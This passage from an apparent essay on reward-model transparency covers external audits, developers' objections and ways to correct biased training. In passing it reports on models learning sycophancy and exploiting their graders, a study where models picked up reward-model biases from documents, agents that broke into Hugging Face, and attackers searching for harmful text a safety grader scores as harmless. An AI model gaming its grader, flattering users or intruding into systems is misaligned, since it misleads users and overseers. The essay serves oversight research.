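A result of 160 out of 210 would be the same percentage but would practically rule out chance, assuming the datasets are independent. Readers also can't check whether they are independent.

The ideal post-mortem would include a sample of scored answers, so others could repeat the comparison. Preparing it would take staff time, and some companies would worry about giving evidence to people suing them. Post-mortems also cover only faults that a company has already found and chosen to discuss.

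#### Confidential access for auditors

Confidential auditors under contract can see live reward signals that a company would never publish. An auditor reviewing GPT-4o's launch process in April 2025 could have found that it didn't require a sycophancy test, and could have run one. Such auditors might have missed the goblins at first, since the early clues came from users' complaints and a staff member's chats. Once those clues appeared, they could have made the same comparison as OpenAI's staff and published the number of datasets.

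The contracts determine how much the public learns. Reuters' *Behind AI Industry's Call for Independent Reviews* (October 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators controlled their own conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not ask to approve the full text, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

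Even a serious incident may lead to only a narrow review. Goyal and colleagues say that in the only external investigation of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. Researchers investigating a reward model under similar terms might confirm a bias that the company had already found, but they would have little time to look for others.

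A small group of auditors will also think of fewer things to test than a large research community. Sharma and colleagues looked for sycophancy, Christian and colleagues for values in one-word answers, and Soumik for a preference for bullet points. Hundreds of researchers with access to an interface could therefore find unlisted biases that six well-informed auditors would miss.

### Developers' objections

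#### Gaming

Publishing a public leaderboard's judge helps people cheat, as the null-model study showed. Outsiders can't exploit a published training grader in the same way, because they can't enter a model in a company's training run. They can still write web pages designed to score well with the grader, in the hope that chatbots will repeat their content. One commenter on *On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models* compared this to search engine optimization, the practice of tailoring pages to rank well in search results.

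Another, less obvious risk is that models will be trained on descriptions of their own graders. The auditing game worked because a model can learn from documents what reward models supposedly score highly and then act on it. Published rubrics and lists of known biases could have a similar effect if they end up in a future model's training data. The risk from one published rubric is probably small, since Sheshadri and colleagues used 40,000 documents to plant a single behaviour in some of their models. Companies can also filter such documents out of their training data.

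Another defence, suggested in the open-sourcing essay, is to publish the reward used in training and keep a separate one secret for testing. The secret reward would catch a model that had learned only to exploit the public one, provided the two did not share the same biases. But outsiders could not check the secret reward.

#### Imitation by competitors

A good reward model contains the results of expensive human work, and a competitor could use its scores to train a copy. Lambert acknowledged this worry in his 2023 post, but said reward models seemed to carry less risk than chatbots, whose answers other developers were already using for training.

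That reply shows only that companies accept a similar risk when they sell access to chatbots, which earn them money. A limit on queries is a better answer. A researcher can find a half-point bias with a few hundred scores, but Skywork used 80,000 comparisons to train its first public series of reward models. A limit of several thousand scores per researcher would therefore allow many tests for bias while making copying slower. Competitors might pool accounts, so the company would also need to verify its users' identities and have them sign a contract.

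Delaying release also probably makes a reward model less useful to competitors who want to imitate it, because old preference data loses value for newer models. A reward model built for an old chatbot remains just as useful for studying the biases that the chatbot learned.

#### Security

Some graders score answers for safety. An attacker who could query one could search for harmful text that it scores as harmless, and a policy trained on the grader's scores might have the same weakness. Lambert and colleagues recommended that researchers look for texts with unexpectedly high or low scores, and an attacker could use the same method.

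This is a good reason to keep safety graders out of a public interface. It is a weaker reason to keep style or helpfulness graders private, and those are the ones most likely to reward length and flattery. If a single reward model covers both safety and style, confidential auditors may be the only people who can test it without adding much risk.

#### Privacy and other people's data

OpenAI's thumbs signal came from real users' conversations, which can include medical or family details. Goyal and colleagues note that people have extracted training data from language models through ordinary API access. A reward model that returns only a number reveals less than a chatbot that writes text, but releasing its weights would give an attacker more information. A company could train a version for release without private conversations, but its biases might differ from the original's.

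Auditors could examine the reward model itself on the company's computers, or ask staff to run tests and return only averages. The average difference in score between flattering and non-flattering responses, taken across thousands of conversations, reveals almost nothing about any one user.

Companies don't always own the right to publish preference data, either. In *Challenges Operationalizing Responsible AI in Open RLHF Research*, Lambert describes how Hugging Face bought data that it intended to share, but legal discussions delayed some releases and stopped others. In his account, the seller still had a say in how the buyer could use the data. Collecting data in-house would probably avoid the problem, but it takes time and money. A company could also negotiate publication rights before it buys.

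### What correction needs besides visibility

#### Old versions

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because it still had the March version, but that version was sycophantic too. Companies therefore need both the old versions and test results for each one, so they know which faults will return if they revert.

Companies also need to keep old evaluators, including their prompts, model weights and the balance between signals. If a new model scores lower for honesty than the last one, and the company has changed its evaluator in the meantime, the new model may be less honest or the new evaluator may be stricter. Scoring both models with both evaluators would show which, but only if the company still has the old evaluator.

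#### Records of where data came from

Going back to an old evaluator doesn't remove a bias from models that have already learned it. Developers train new models partly on answers from earlier ones, so the bias can continue after the reward that caused it has gone. Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of a new model's examples comes from the previous model, the rest are free of the bias, and each model reproduces the habits in its examples at the same rate. If $e_0$ is the excess rate of a habit when the company removes the reward, the excess after $t$ generations is

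$$e_t=\rho^t e_0.$$

After three generations, one-eighth of the excess remains if half of the examples come from the previous model, and almost three-quarters remains if 90% do. Real training can be worse, because another reward may strengthen the habit again.

OpenAI could filter creature words out of its training data because they are easy to list. Flattery and a preference for love over freedom can't be filtered with a word list. To remove them, a company would need to record which model wrote each example and which evaluator selected it. Staff could then remove or recheck everything a faulty evaluator had approved, even if they couldn't spot the bias in the text.

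Investigators need the same records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists the material for tracing a fault this way, including saved copies of the model, the training data and the pipeline that produced them. An investigator who has all of these is usually the model's owner. A regulator arriving after an incident usually has only the inputs, the outputs and whatever the owner agrees to share. If the owner never kept the records, the regulator can't get them even if the owner cooperates fully.

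#### Tests on the trained model

A repaired evaluator can pass every test and still train a faulty model, because the policy may learn another way to raise its score. The final check therefore has to use the policy's own answers and cover more than the bias the company just corrected.

Such tests are becoming easier to build. Anthropic had an AI agent write tests for behaviours that researchers described to it, and 88% of its attempts could distinguish models with a planted behaviour from models without it. Another agent, which wasn't told what problems to look for, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people still had to read many transcripts to decide which of its findings were real.

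Confirming the cause of a bias by retraining a leading model without the suspect reward would be very expensive. Retraining a small model would cost far less, but it might not develop the same bias.
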